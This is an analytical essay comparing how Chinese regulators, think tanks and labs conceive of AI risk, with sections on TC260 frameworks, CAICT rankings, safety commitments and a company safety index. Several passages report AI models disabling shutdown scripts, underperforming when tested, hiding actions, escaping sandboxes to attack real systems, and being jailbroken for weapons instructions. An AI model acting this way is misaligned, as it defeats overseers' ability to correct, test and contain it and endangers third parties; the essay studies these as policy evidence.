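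Distrust makes labs less likely to believe the information that does reach them from the other side. When Anthropic warns that distilled models lack safeguards, it is both describing a risk and attacking competitors. China's Commerce Ministry dismissed the US agencies' advisory as an attempt to secure an American monopoly. A Chinese lab that sees every American warning as an attempt to hold back competitors is less likely to copy Western mistakes, but it may also ignore a true warning.

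## What do Chinese labs and regulators count as a risk?

A Chinese official and an American engineer can both call AI safety a priority but have different dangers in mind. Chinese documents on AI safety use the word *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security, and officials often use it for political stability too. Any comparison of how dangerous the two sides consider AI should first establish what each is worried about.

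### One word for safety and security

English speakers mostly use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against attackers. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. The standards committee TC260, which writes many of China's technical rules for AI, translates it both ways on the title page of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). It is "safety" in the title and "security" in the committee's full name, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. In the preface to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), the state think tank CAICT compares the *anquan* of AI with that of networks and data, which English speakers would call security. The newsletter ChinAI avoided the choice by writing "Safety/Security" when it translated a CAICT title.

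The government uses *anquan* more broadly still. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe what they heard at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. Paul Triolo writes that *anquan* has more often meant public safety and social stability than loss of control or the use of AI for hacking and weapons. Alvin Graylin's contacts close to the regulators described the working definition of safety as security and control of information. Much of this is content security, which means keeping prohibited material, including material prohibited for political reasons, out of a model's outputs.

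A translation can therefore suggest agreement where there is none. If a company announces that its model has passed an *anquan* assessment, an English reader may think engineers checked whether the model could help someone make a bioweapon, when in fact they checked whether it criticizes the Communist Party. Alex Colville of China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, argued in 2025 that Western observers were making this mistake. He cited, for example, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

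A reader could also go wrong by taking every mention of *anquan* to mean censorship, and so miss passages about AI systems that deceive their testers. The instructions for developers in a document are a better guide to its meaning than the translated word. For example, a bank of questions about socialist values and an emergency stop for an AI agent are both *anquan* measures, but they deal with different dangers.

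Other vocabulary causes trouble too. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that China is further along with AI systems that improve themselves than many people in the West realize, partly because Chinese researchers describe the work in different terms. Catherine Thorbecke reports this in a Bloomberg column, The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

### What a model has to pass before launch

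To launch a model legally in China, a company must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, and meet the CAC's standards. According to China Media Project, the standards that took effect in November 2025 require the developer to filter its training data, label data by set methods, and build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly. The questions must cover every type of content the model generates, in every language the service supports. The developer then puts them to its own model and checks whether the answers are safe.

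The standards list 31 main risks. Some match international standards, but violations of "core socialist values" come at the top. These violations include undermining national unity, promoting terrorism and extremism, and endangering national security.

Such labels would look familiar to a Western official, but they cover different things. One of the main bodies that helped draft the standards also helped write a set of sample questions, which its publishers marketed as a supplement. In that set, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, a public artwork as terrorism and extremism, and negative foreign opinion of China as a national security risk.

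Colville tested one of these topics by asking three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 named no programs and said that the Chinese government was working hard to preserve the culture of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, along with government-sponsored ones. A single question is only an illustration, but Colville reached DeepSeek's model through an outside provider, which suggests that its answer came from training and not just from a filter on DeepSeek's own website.

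The filing produces a great deal of evidence that Western labs don't collect, but most of it concerns a danger they don't assess. A model could give an approved answer to all 2,000 questions and still be very good at hacking into a bank, so the filing adds little to a joint estimate of the dangers Western labs do assess.

The filing also affects what labs spend their time on. A lab can't launch if it fails the filing, but it may face no penalty for never testing for loss of control. Graylin found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority, and that developers already consider the existing rules a burden. Several people told him that labs short of computing power are more likely to cut corners. They had a reason to say this because they were arguing against American chip controls, but a lab with few chips could plausibly run the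 compulsory tests first.

China's internet regulator, the CAC, has shown that it can delay a launch. In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. But Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, conclude that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as lesser concerns.

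### Three versions of a risk list

China's regulators also have a much longer, non-binding list of AI risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 has published a version of it every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was meant to implement the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative and to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. It separated risks inherent in models, data and AI systems from those that arise in use, which it divided into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets this classification beside the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists only four systemic risks: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.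 Because the Chinese framework classifies risks by where they arise, rather than starting from large harms as the European list does, it can include a chatbot's wrong answer and the end of human control as items of the same kind.

Version 1.0 already included loss of control. CNA reports that TC260 wrote that it could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself, develop self-awareness and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Six months earlier, the Beijing meeting of Chinese and Western scientists had set a red line against AI copying itself. Experts on both sides were already discussing the idea, so its appearance in version 1.0 is weak evidence that Chinese regulators identified the danger independently, though TC260 may not have got the idea from that meeting.

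In *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, Lin (2025) calls version 2.0, from September 2025, a significant upgrade. Sheehan and Singer see a marked change from version 1.0 in areas including weapons. TC260 warned that extremists and terrorists might learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons from AI systems that look up documents as they answer. It asked developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of their training data. The English text calls this risk a "loss of control" over knowledge, meaning that the knowledge spreads, not that an AI system escapes.

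Version 2.0 added a scenario for loss of control in the usual sense, in which AI suddenly becomes far more intelligent than expected, then gathers resources and seeks power. TC260 recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, with humans keeping the final decision. An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the aim was to guard against risks to human survival.

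Version 2.0 also contained what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models, including that criminals could use them to train malicious models. As a remedy, it proposed only that developers do more to assess how flaws spread from one model to another, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

China Daily's (2025) report on the framework covered self-aware AI that tries to break free of human control. It also covered more ordinary worries about falling demand for labor and data centers' consumption of electricity, land and water.

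### Version 3.0: from possible to already visible

TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the annual national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface, TC260 goes further than the earlier warnings about future AI. It writes that AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimize and recursively improve themselves (usually called "recursive self-improvement" in English), and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of progress will escape human foresight and control.

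The wording on loss of control also became more concrete. Under risks inherent in models, TC260 lists models that take permissions and resources without authorization, deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives three examples. Some models disabled the script meant to shut them down. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favorable result. In the third, models broke out of their isolated environment and into real outside systems while trying to raise their test scores.

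TC260 credits these examples to industry reports without naming the models or companies. The third closely matches what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. If that is the case TC260 had in mind, a Chinese regulator raised its concern about loss of control because of an American accident that an American company investigated. The accident is still good evidence, and a careful regulator should use it. But if a Western lab cites the same accident, TC260's agreement would not be an independent second opinion, because both would be relying on the same facts.

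Other entries are harder to trace to Western lists. TC260 counts export controls as an inherent risk of AI, because "individual countries" can cut off the supply of chips, software and services. It also treats closed models as a source of danger, because their developers design the safeguards centrally, under rules that outsiders can't easily audit and users can't adjust. A Western lab that sells access to a closed model is unlikely to list this as a risk.

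OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, finds that version 3.0 includes all the catastrophic risks in the American debate and several that American documents lack. The additions include threats to the state's ideology, cognitive warfare, damage to cultural diversity and "information cocoons", in which people see only what they already like. Not all of these are Chinese ideas. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "information cocoon", and harmful manipulation is on the European list.

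The commentary also argues that Americans see AI risk as technology escaping human control, while China sees it as technology escaping the order of state and society. Much of version 3.0 fits that description, but TC260 also writes in it that AI must always remain under human control and that China should study common rules for catastrophic risks. Sheehan and Singer suggest how the two concerns are connected when they describe the Party's fear that AI could escape human control, and therefore Party control.

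### How much weight the framework carries

The legal scholar Wen Yuheng says in a television interview, reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that the framework is not a mandatory law but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. China also tends to turn such guidance into rules quickly. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the voluntary risk management framework of the American standards agency NIST, but expect the Chinese one to become binding much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force within the year.

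Chinese regulators are starting to issue rules on loss of control. CNA reports that in May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and required developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behavior. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. An agent that deletes the wrong files would count as operational loss of control, so these rules could be useful even if regulators don't believe that AI might threaten humanity.

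The framework's intended audience is less clear. Thorbecke thinks version 3.0 is clearly aimed at a Western audience, noting that it also came out in English. If so, its warnings might reflect Chinese diplomacy more than Chinese beliefs, particularly since it came out shortly before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. But the two earlier versions also had official English translations, and Sheehan and Singer still judged version 2.0 to be aimed mainly at a domestic audience, partly because TC260 launched it at the cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later. Version 3.0 came out at the same domestic event. Chinese companies also help draft the framework, and the acknowledgments in version 2.0 include Alibaba and Huawei.

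### Why CAICT ranked loss of control medium-low

CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety in November 2025. According to a summary in AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the research group Concordia AI, the report ranks risks by how severe they would be, how likely they are and how mature the technology behind them is. This ranking shows more than a list would about which risks CAICT takes most seriously.

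In this scheme, severe and likely harms that current systems already cause have high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries have medium priority because they are likely but less severe. CAICT put loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the medium-to-low category. It considered the potential severity very high, but the near-term likelihood low and the technology immature. It recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

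CAICT's reasons for its ranking include a risk estimate, which is rare in these documents, but the ranking doesn't follow from the estimate alone. For example, a data leak might have a 50% chance of happening this year and do one unit of harm, while loss of control might have a 0.1% chance and do 10,000 units. With these made-up numbers, the expected harm is half a unit from the leak and 10 units from loss of control. A Western lab could therefore agree with CAICT about likelihood and still rank loss of control first by giving more weight to severity.

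CAICT's third criterion widens the difference. Loss of control over AGI is unlikely in the near term largely because nobody has built AGI, so counting the technology's immaturity separately lowers the ranking again for much the same reason. This has a practical defense, since regulators can do more about leaking chatbots than about systems that don't exist yet. On that reasoning, though, "medium-low" reflects where CAICT thinks the government should work first, rather than how dangerous it thinks advanced AI would be.

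Some of CAICT's evidence is thin. It discusses AI self-awareness as a frontier risk and cites a case of AI agents talking to each other in a non-human language, but computers routinely exchange data in codes that people can't read. AI Safety in China describes the lack of anything on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons as surprising, because CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance. CAICT did test 15 open-source coding models for hacking risks.

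CAICT says Chinese and foreign safety tests differ in subject matter. The methods overlap, but foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests mostly check whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

The ranking also predates the events of 2026. It rested mainly on the premise that loss of control was unlikely soon, and the attack on Hugging Face is evidence about how likely at least the milder forms are. According to CNA, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called on 1 September 2026 for particular vigilance about frontier models that get around their test environments and attack real systems.

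### CnAISDA and the people between the two worlds

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests advanced models, and foreign observers used to ask where China's was. Triolo describes the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as a network of organizations, though it looked like China's equivalent when it appeared at the AI summit in Paris in early 2025. At the 2026 conference in Shanghai, it was one of several bodies involved in safety, along with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, an institute at Tsinghua University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, CAICT, TC260 and the labs themselves.

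Triolo sees a division of labor in which Shanghai builds the tools for testing models and Beijing works out which risks to test for and why. He thinks the network could become an important partner for foreign institutes, but it is weaker as a check on the labs. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, the most capable tester, also builds frontier models and receives government support. Triolo finds little public evidence that it can demand access to other companies' models before release or that its findings determine whether regulators approve them.

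A fairly small group of experts takes part in both these bodies and foreign forums. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose Beijing institute studies catastrophic and existential risks, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report on global AI safety. About 40 Chinese and international experts contributed. It was published in November 2025 at the World Internet Conference, covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence, and proposes emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments. The CAC organizes that conference, so the report could influence the regulator, according to AI Safety in China. But the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI, which suggests that the experts were much more concerned about these risks than the political leadership was.

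Some of the people who work on China's content rules also collaborate with Western researchers. China Media Project found that two scientists who contributed to the CAC's testing standards had also written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer, the two Carnegie Endowment researchers who analyzed version 2.0. The same person can therefore help write a test on socialist values and a paper on catastrophic risk. It also means that the two groups have often already talked when Chinese documents resemble Western safety papers, or when Western analysts notice the resemblance.

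Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council, China's cabinet, to have the power to suspend the development of AI systems that could threaten human survival, and cites warnings from leading AI scientists. He acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a general AI law.

By 2026 these concerns had reached China's top leadership. Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI had to stay safe and controllable, and a leading AI safety researcher joked to Triolo's group that the safety passages "could have been written by me". In September, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the regulator had flagged both loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks. The experts or the summer's accidents may have persuaded the officials. Wang Lihong's warning sounds a lot like a description of the accidents.

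### What people in the labs say

Documents from regulators and think tanks are only indirect evidence about labs, which run their own tests and may disagree with the government. Graylin left Shanghai with the impression that Chinese labs gave little priority to loss of control, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

He also reports that Chinese labs define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work", not as a conscious or godlike system, and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A lab that thinks of AGI as a very good worker may worry first about lost jobs and costly mistakes. But OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI similarly, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system doesn't need to be conscious to escape human control, so two labs could share this definition and still disagree completely about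 the danger.

DeepSeek has written about one such danger in its own research. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his co-authors warn in a 2026 paper that the behavior of AI agents can be "untrustworthy", The Korea Times reports. Liang has little to gain from exaggerating the problem, since his company wants people to use its models, and DeepSeek has its own agents to observe. As separate evidence, the paper could count for more than another official document. But "untrustworthy" could mean that an agent makes careless mistakes or that it cheats to get a better score, and warning of either is not the same as predicting that people will lose control of advanced AI.

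Eric Xu, rotating chairman of Huawei, which makes both chips and AI models, offers a different explanation for Chinese labs' silence. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the kind of risk that American companies were debating, and said Chinese developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks". If Xu is right, a Chinese lab's lack of alarm is weak evidence that the danger is small, because the lab hasn't yet built anything that would reveal it. Speeding up would also suit Huawei's business, since it sells AI chips. If Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, Xu's explanation would not hold for long, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has already bypassed a test sandbox.

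People in the labs describe regulation differently depending on the setting. According to the headline of a November 2025 article by Vincent Chow, listed by AI Safety in China, DeepSeek and Alibaba researchers endorsed China's "misunderstood" regulatory framework. Developers who spoke anonymously to Graylin called the rules burdensome. Both views can be sincere, since someone can support a regulatory system and still find it burdensome. But a Chinese company depends on the regulator's approval, so its public praise is poor evidence of what its engineers believe about risk.

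Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI and works with experts in both countries, told CNA that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but frame and prioritize them differently. He is well placed to know, but he gave no figures, and the experts who attend international safety meetings are probably more worried than the average engineer. A survey of staff at labs in both countries would test his claim better, provided it asked separately about their risk estimates and their risk tolerance.

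### A separate conception of risk, or an imported list?

China may have adopted an international list of catastrophic risks and added it to a system built to control information. The order of events supports this interpretation. Binding content rules came first, and non-binding frameworks, which experts with foreign contacts helped write, later added weapons and loss of control. The scenarios are the ones Western researchers discuss, and at least one of the real cases appears to be American. Colville's work on the filing also supports this interpretation, as does Graylin's finding that regulators still pay little attention to catastrophic misuse.

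On the other reading, China has its own conception of risk, in which political instability, dependence on foreign technology and runaway AI all threaten the state's ability to keep order. This explains why export controls and self-improving models appear in the same list, and why China's rules focus on what an agent is doing and who can stop it. A government that fears disorder has good reason to worry about AI that ignores commands, even without Western arguments about AI risk.

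The imported list seems to better explain which catastrophic risks appear in Chinese documents, while the domestic conception better explains their order and the reasons for acting on them. This distinction matters for independence because a ranking can be entirely Chinese and still contain no new information about how likely a catastrophe is. In version 3.0, TC260 calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority", while also demanding prompt action on threats to human survival. A Western lab can learn something from this about how China weighs benefits against dangers, but not whether China expects more or less danger than the lab does.

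The entries with no obvious Western source may be the most informative, but several of them also serve Chinese interests. A country under export controls will naturally call those controls a risk, and an industry that competes with closed American models will point out that nobody can inspect them. Both points may still be correct, just as an American company's warnings about Chinese models may be.

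TC260's treatment of open-weight models deserves more trust here. In version 3.0, TC260 says that people can remove or weaken the safeguards of open models and that developers cannot fix every copy once a flaw is found. Chinese labs have built much of their international reputation on open weights, so a Chinese standards body gains nothing commercially by admitting this. American labs that keep their models closed profit from making the same argument.

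## Are Chinese safety commitments home-grown, copied or weaker?

Regulators and think tanks write most of China's lists of AI risks, but Chinese companies have also made safety promises in their own names. A few did so at an international summit, and many more through a domestic industry body. The domestic promises closely resemble the international ones, so they may reflect what Chinese institutions had read more than how dangerous Chinese labs think their models are.

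### Two sets of promises

At an AI summit hosted by Britain and South Korea in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made the voluntary promises set out in the two governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In it, the company would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable and explain how it chose them. If it could not keep a model's risk below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

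Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the sixteen original signatories. The UK government highlighted its signature, announcing that companies "including from China and the UAE" had agreed to hold back models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025, days before the French summit. Two American companies joined with them. CAICT still counted 20 signatories that September, so DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had not signed.

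DeepSeek and Alibaba made their safety commitments through a Chinese industry group, the China AI Industry Alliance. In December 2024 they were among the 17 companies that signed its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Z.ai, MiniMax, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance's cloud business also signed, but Moonshot was not on the list. CAICT, which drafted the text, counted 22 signatories by January 2026.

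Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that Chinese and Western companies had quietly agreed that safeguards were needed. He finds that the Chinese commitments, published seven months after the Seoul commitments, make similar promises, sometimes in identical language, and concludes that the Seoul commitments probably inspired them directly. Chinese institutions had a reason to present the commitments as their own, because ideas last longer in Chinese politics if they have recognized Chinese roots. Singer gives an earlier example from 2023, when China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI risks.

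| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility | Assign roles and sufficient resources | Name a safety leader and set up a specialist team |
| Testing | Assess risks before deployment; look for "severe and novel threats" | Test before each release or update, with emphasis on reasoning and on fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
| Limits | Publish thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | Set "realistic" risk baselines |
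| If a model exceeds the limits | Do not develop or deploy it unless mitigation works | No equivalent |
| Publication | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Disclose safety measures, with no deadline |
| Information for users | Capabilities, limitations and inappropriate uses | Capabilities, fields of use, limitations and risks |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights, including from insiders | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt user data, test infrastructure for weaknesses |
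| Open-source models | No specific promise | "Appropriate safety measures" |

The Chinese and Seoul commitments closely match on teams, testing and information for users. The Chinese signatories promised more on data and infrastructure. Unlike the Seoul signatories, they also made a specific promise about open-source models, which many of them release.

The most important difference is that the Chinese text has no thresholds. A company that follows the Seoul text has to announce its risk tolerance before it sees how its next model performs and then keep to it, while one that follows the Chinese text can set a baseline privately and change it later. Singer suggests that the Chinese government didn't want to appear to overregulate an industry it needed for economic growth, particularly after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. If so, the omission reflects the government's incentives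 and isn't evidence of whether Chinese labs consider severe harm less likely.

CAICT also leaves the thresholds out when it describes the Seoul promises. In its January 2026 report, it says only that the signatories promised to complete specified tests before release.

### The second round

At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, CnAISDA, China's network of AI safety organizations, launched a revised version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It keeps most of the earlier wording but adds promises to cooperate internationally and to assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk settings. It still includes no thresholds.

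In 2024 the companies promised to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, which was the closest the text came to mentioning loss of control. The 2025 version omits that phrase. But Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped release the 2025 version, published its own framework covering loss of control at the same conference. The omission is therefore poor evidence that Chinese experts had stopped worrying about loss of control.

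Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, describe DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from this second round. A reader disputes this in a comment below the article, saying that the new text was a plan for future work that no company had signed yet, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out its original promises. The published text supports part of the objection, since it presents the members of CnAISDA as the initiators and lists no companies. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it changed its mind.

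### Which promises have companies kept?

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check because it had a deadline. Elmgren and colleagues found in October 2025 that compliance was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had kept their promises.

Western signatories have a mixed record too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks by June 2026, but China's Z.ai and France's Mistral had not. Both had signed in Seoul and were by then sixteen months late.

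Publishing a framework also fulfills only part of the promise. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), an earlier assessment of the same five Western companies, rated two as having substantially put their frameworks into practice and one as still working on it. The institute, which relied partly on the companies' own answers, could not tell for the other two.

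Compliance with the Chinese promises is harder to judge. CAICT reports that in July 2025, 18 signatories disclosed 43 practices, including how they organize their safety teams, test their models and respond to emergencies. That is an average of 2.4 practices per company, for six promises. CAICT leaves verification for the future and suggests that outside testing could establish whether the disclosures are true. Even outside testing could not easily show that a company had failed to set a "realistic" baseline.

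### Red lines and yellow lines

China's most detailed framework for severe AI risks comes from Concordia AI and the state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory. They published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and had replaced it with version 2.0 by the second half of 2026. Its six parts are risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance, according to AI45Lab's *Publications* page.

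The framework has two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. A yellow line is an early warning that a model may be approaching a red line, at which point the developer should strengthen its safeguards. In its report on the first tests, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory used these thresholds to place models in a green, yellow or red zone. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report in February.

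Test scores alone cannot show whether a model crosses a red line defined by an outcome. An assessor also has to work out how the model could cause that outcome. A companion document from 2026, Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, shows how to do this. The assessor considers where the model runs, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do and how well society could cope. Suppose a model can find flaws in the software that hospitals use. The same ability is much more dangerous if anyone can download the model than if a few security engineers use it on a closed network, and it becomes less dangerous once the hospitals have fixed the flaws.

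Some of the framework's ideas have a clear Western source. *Towards AI-45° Law*, a 2024 paper that helped shape the laboratory's approach, introduces the yellow line to "complement and extend" assessment schemes such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. That policy requires stronger safeguards as models gain more dangerous abilities. The yellow line works in much the same way, since models above it need more rigorous tests than the basic ones required below it.

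Elmgren and colleagues report that the laboratory also used Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI Security Institute. They add that Jack Clark of Anthropic saw the laboratory's work converging with British and American evaluations in both the risks and the methods. Shared tools and methods make results easier to compare, but a flaw in the software or test design could mislead both sides.

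The Chinese contribution is mainly the way the parts fit together. The "AI-45° Law" is the principle that safety should improve at the same pace as capability, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. The two can't actually be measured against each other, since nobody has a common unit for them. The separate warning line makes it easier to act early, although the Seoul signatories had already promised to monitor how close their models were to a threshold. Explicitly considering where a model runs could matter more, because it gives assessors a reason to treat an open-weight model differently from an equally capable closed one.

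The framework describes what experts at a state-backed laboratory and a safety organization consider dangerous. Shanghai AI Laboratory also builds models but, unlike Moonshot or Z.ai, doesn't depend on selling them. The framework's thresholds do not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, which could accept the reasoning behind them and still release a model that falls in the red zone.

### What the commercial labs have published

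Among the leading commercial labs in China, Z.ai has come closest to publishing a safety framework. When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, it had found no such framework from Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Z.ai then co-wrote the open-weight framework with Concordia AI, and three of the framework's eight contributors work at Z.ai.

Tse and colleagues take their red and yellow lines from version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. They argue that developers of open-weight models should set more cautious triggers than developers of closed ones, because they lose control of a model once people download it. This admission is fairly credible coming from Z.ai, because its business benefits from releasing weights.

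They leave loss of control out of their list of risks to analyse because they see no substantial evidence that releasing the weights makes it worse. The choice is questionable, since they themselves warn that further training can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards and that flaws, including an ability to get around monitoring, can spread into many other products. If such a model stopped obeying its users, Z.ai could not switch off the copies. They say they will add loss of control if the evidence changes.

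The open-weight framework addresses developers in general, so it is closer to an industry guide than to a promise about the next GLM model. To keep its Seoul promise, a company must state what it will do with its own models. Still, a commercial Chinese lab has now put its name to a document that discusses severe risks and thresholds, which none of the three Chinese labs in the index had done by June.

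Other Chinese companies describe their safety work in less specific terms. Mint reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek says it tests for safety throughout development and recommends human approval before AI agents carry out significant operations. Alibaba's Qwen has principles on reliability, privacy and human oversight, and Tencent has a safety framework that covers data, algorithms and operations. None of these descriptions lists dangerous capabilities and what the company would do if its model had them.

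ByteDance has reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, on the same level as its video app Douyin and its AI research team Seed. This could give safety staff more influence. But the work TechNode describes is mostly finding, generating and cleaning training data and checking its quality, and the department grew out of a data team that ByteDance set up in 2023. Better data can make a model safer, but the department's existence doesn't show that ByteDance is testing for severe risks.

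### How nine companies score

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, graded nine AI companies in summer 2026. It collected public evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts, including the US-based computer scientist Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, the head of the Beijing institute, then graded the areas they knew best from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The Future of Life Institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get each company's overall score.

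| Company | Base | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
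| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The six Western companies average 1.54 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. But the Western scores differ by as much as 2.33 points, nearly three times the gap between the averages. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the Western average falls to 0.77, almost the same as the Chinese one. The clearest divide is between those three companies and the other six, so whether a lab is Western is a poor guide to how it handles risk.

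The Chinese scores fall within a narrower range, but Z.ai and Alibaba still scored almost twice as high as DeepSeek. Reviewers found Z.ai more transparent than the other Chinese companies and credited Alibaba with disclosing how its models misbehave.

All three Chinese companies received an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside checks on them. But Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta, xAI and Mistral on current harms, which covers safety test scores, privacy and how companies responded to incidents. When the letter grades for current harms are converted to points, the Chinese average is 1.4, slightly higher than the Western average of 1.2. Larger companies may have more incidents because more people use their products. This area also measures ordinary harms, so good grades in it don't show that a company can recognize a catastrophic risk.

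### Are Chinese norms weaker?

There is a strong case that Chinese norms are weaker, if a norm is something a company publicly commits to and can be held to. By June 2026, no Chinese company in the index had published thresholds for severe risks. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, and reviewers found little to grade in any of the three companies' risk assessments. Elmgren and colleagues also consider Chinese safety research and policy far less mature than their American counterparts.

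There are also signs of weak safeguards. According to Mint, Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons. Moonshot was not among the first signatories of the Chinese commitments and is not in the index. One case doesn't establish a difference between countries, since people have also jailbroken American models.

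Critics see publishing weights as itself a weaker safety norm. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates safety frameworks, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, replies that open models help defenders. His company used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to respond to the attack by OpenAI's agents. Papadatos thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders. The two disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the harms, so a lab that publishes its weights may simply share Delangue's estimate.

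One argument against the claim is that Chinese companies have to meet the government's filing requirements before launch, whatever they have promised voluntarily. Voluntary promises can also become binding. Singer notes that an earlier pledge from the same industry alliance helped lay the foundations for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The institute's reviewers could consult a summary of Chinese law, and the index attributes the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to the regulatory environment.

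These duties mostly concern content and cannot replace a threshold for bioweapons, but they show that companies can be regulated even if they have no safety documents of their own.

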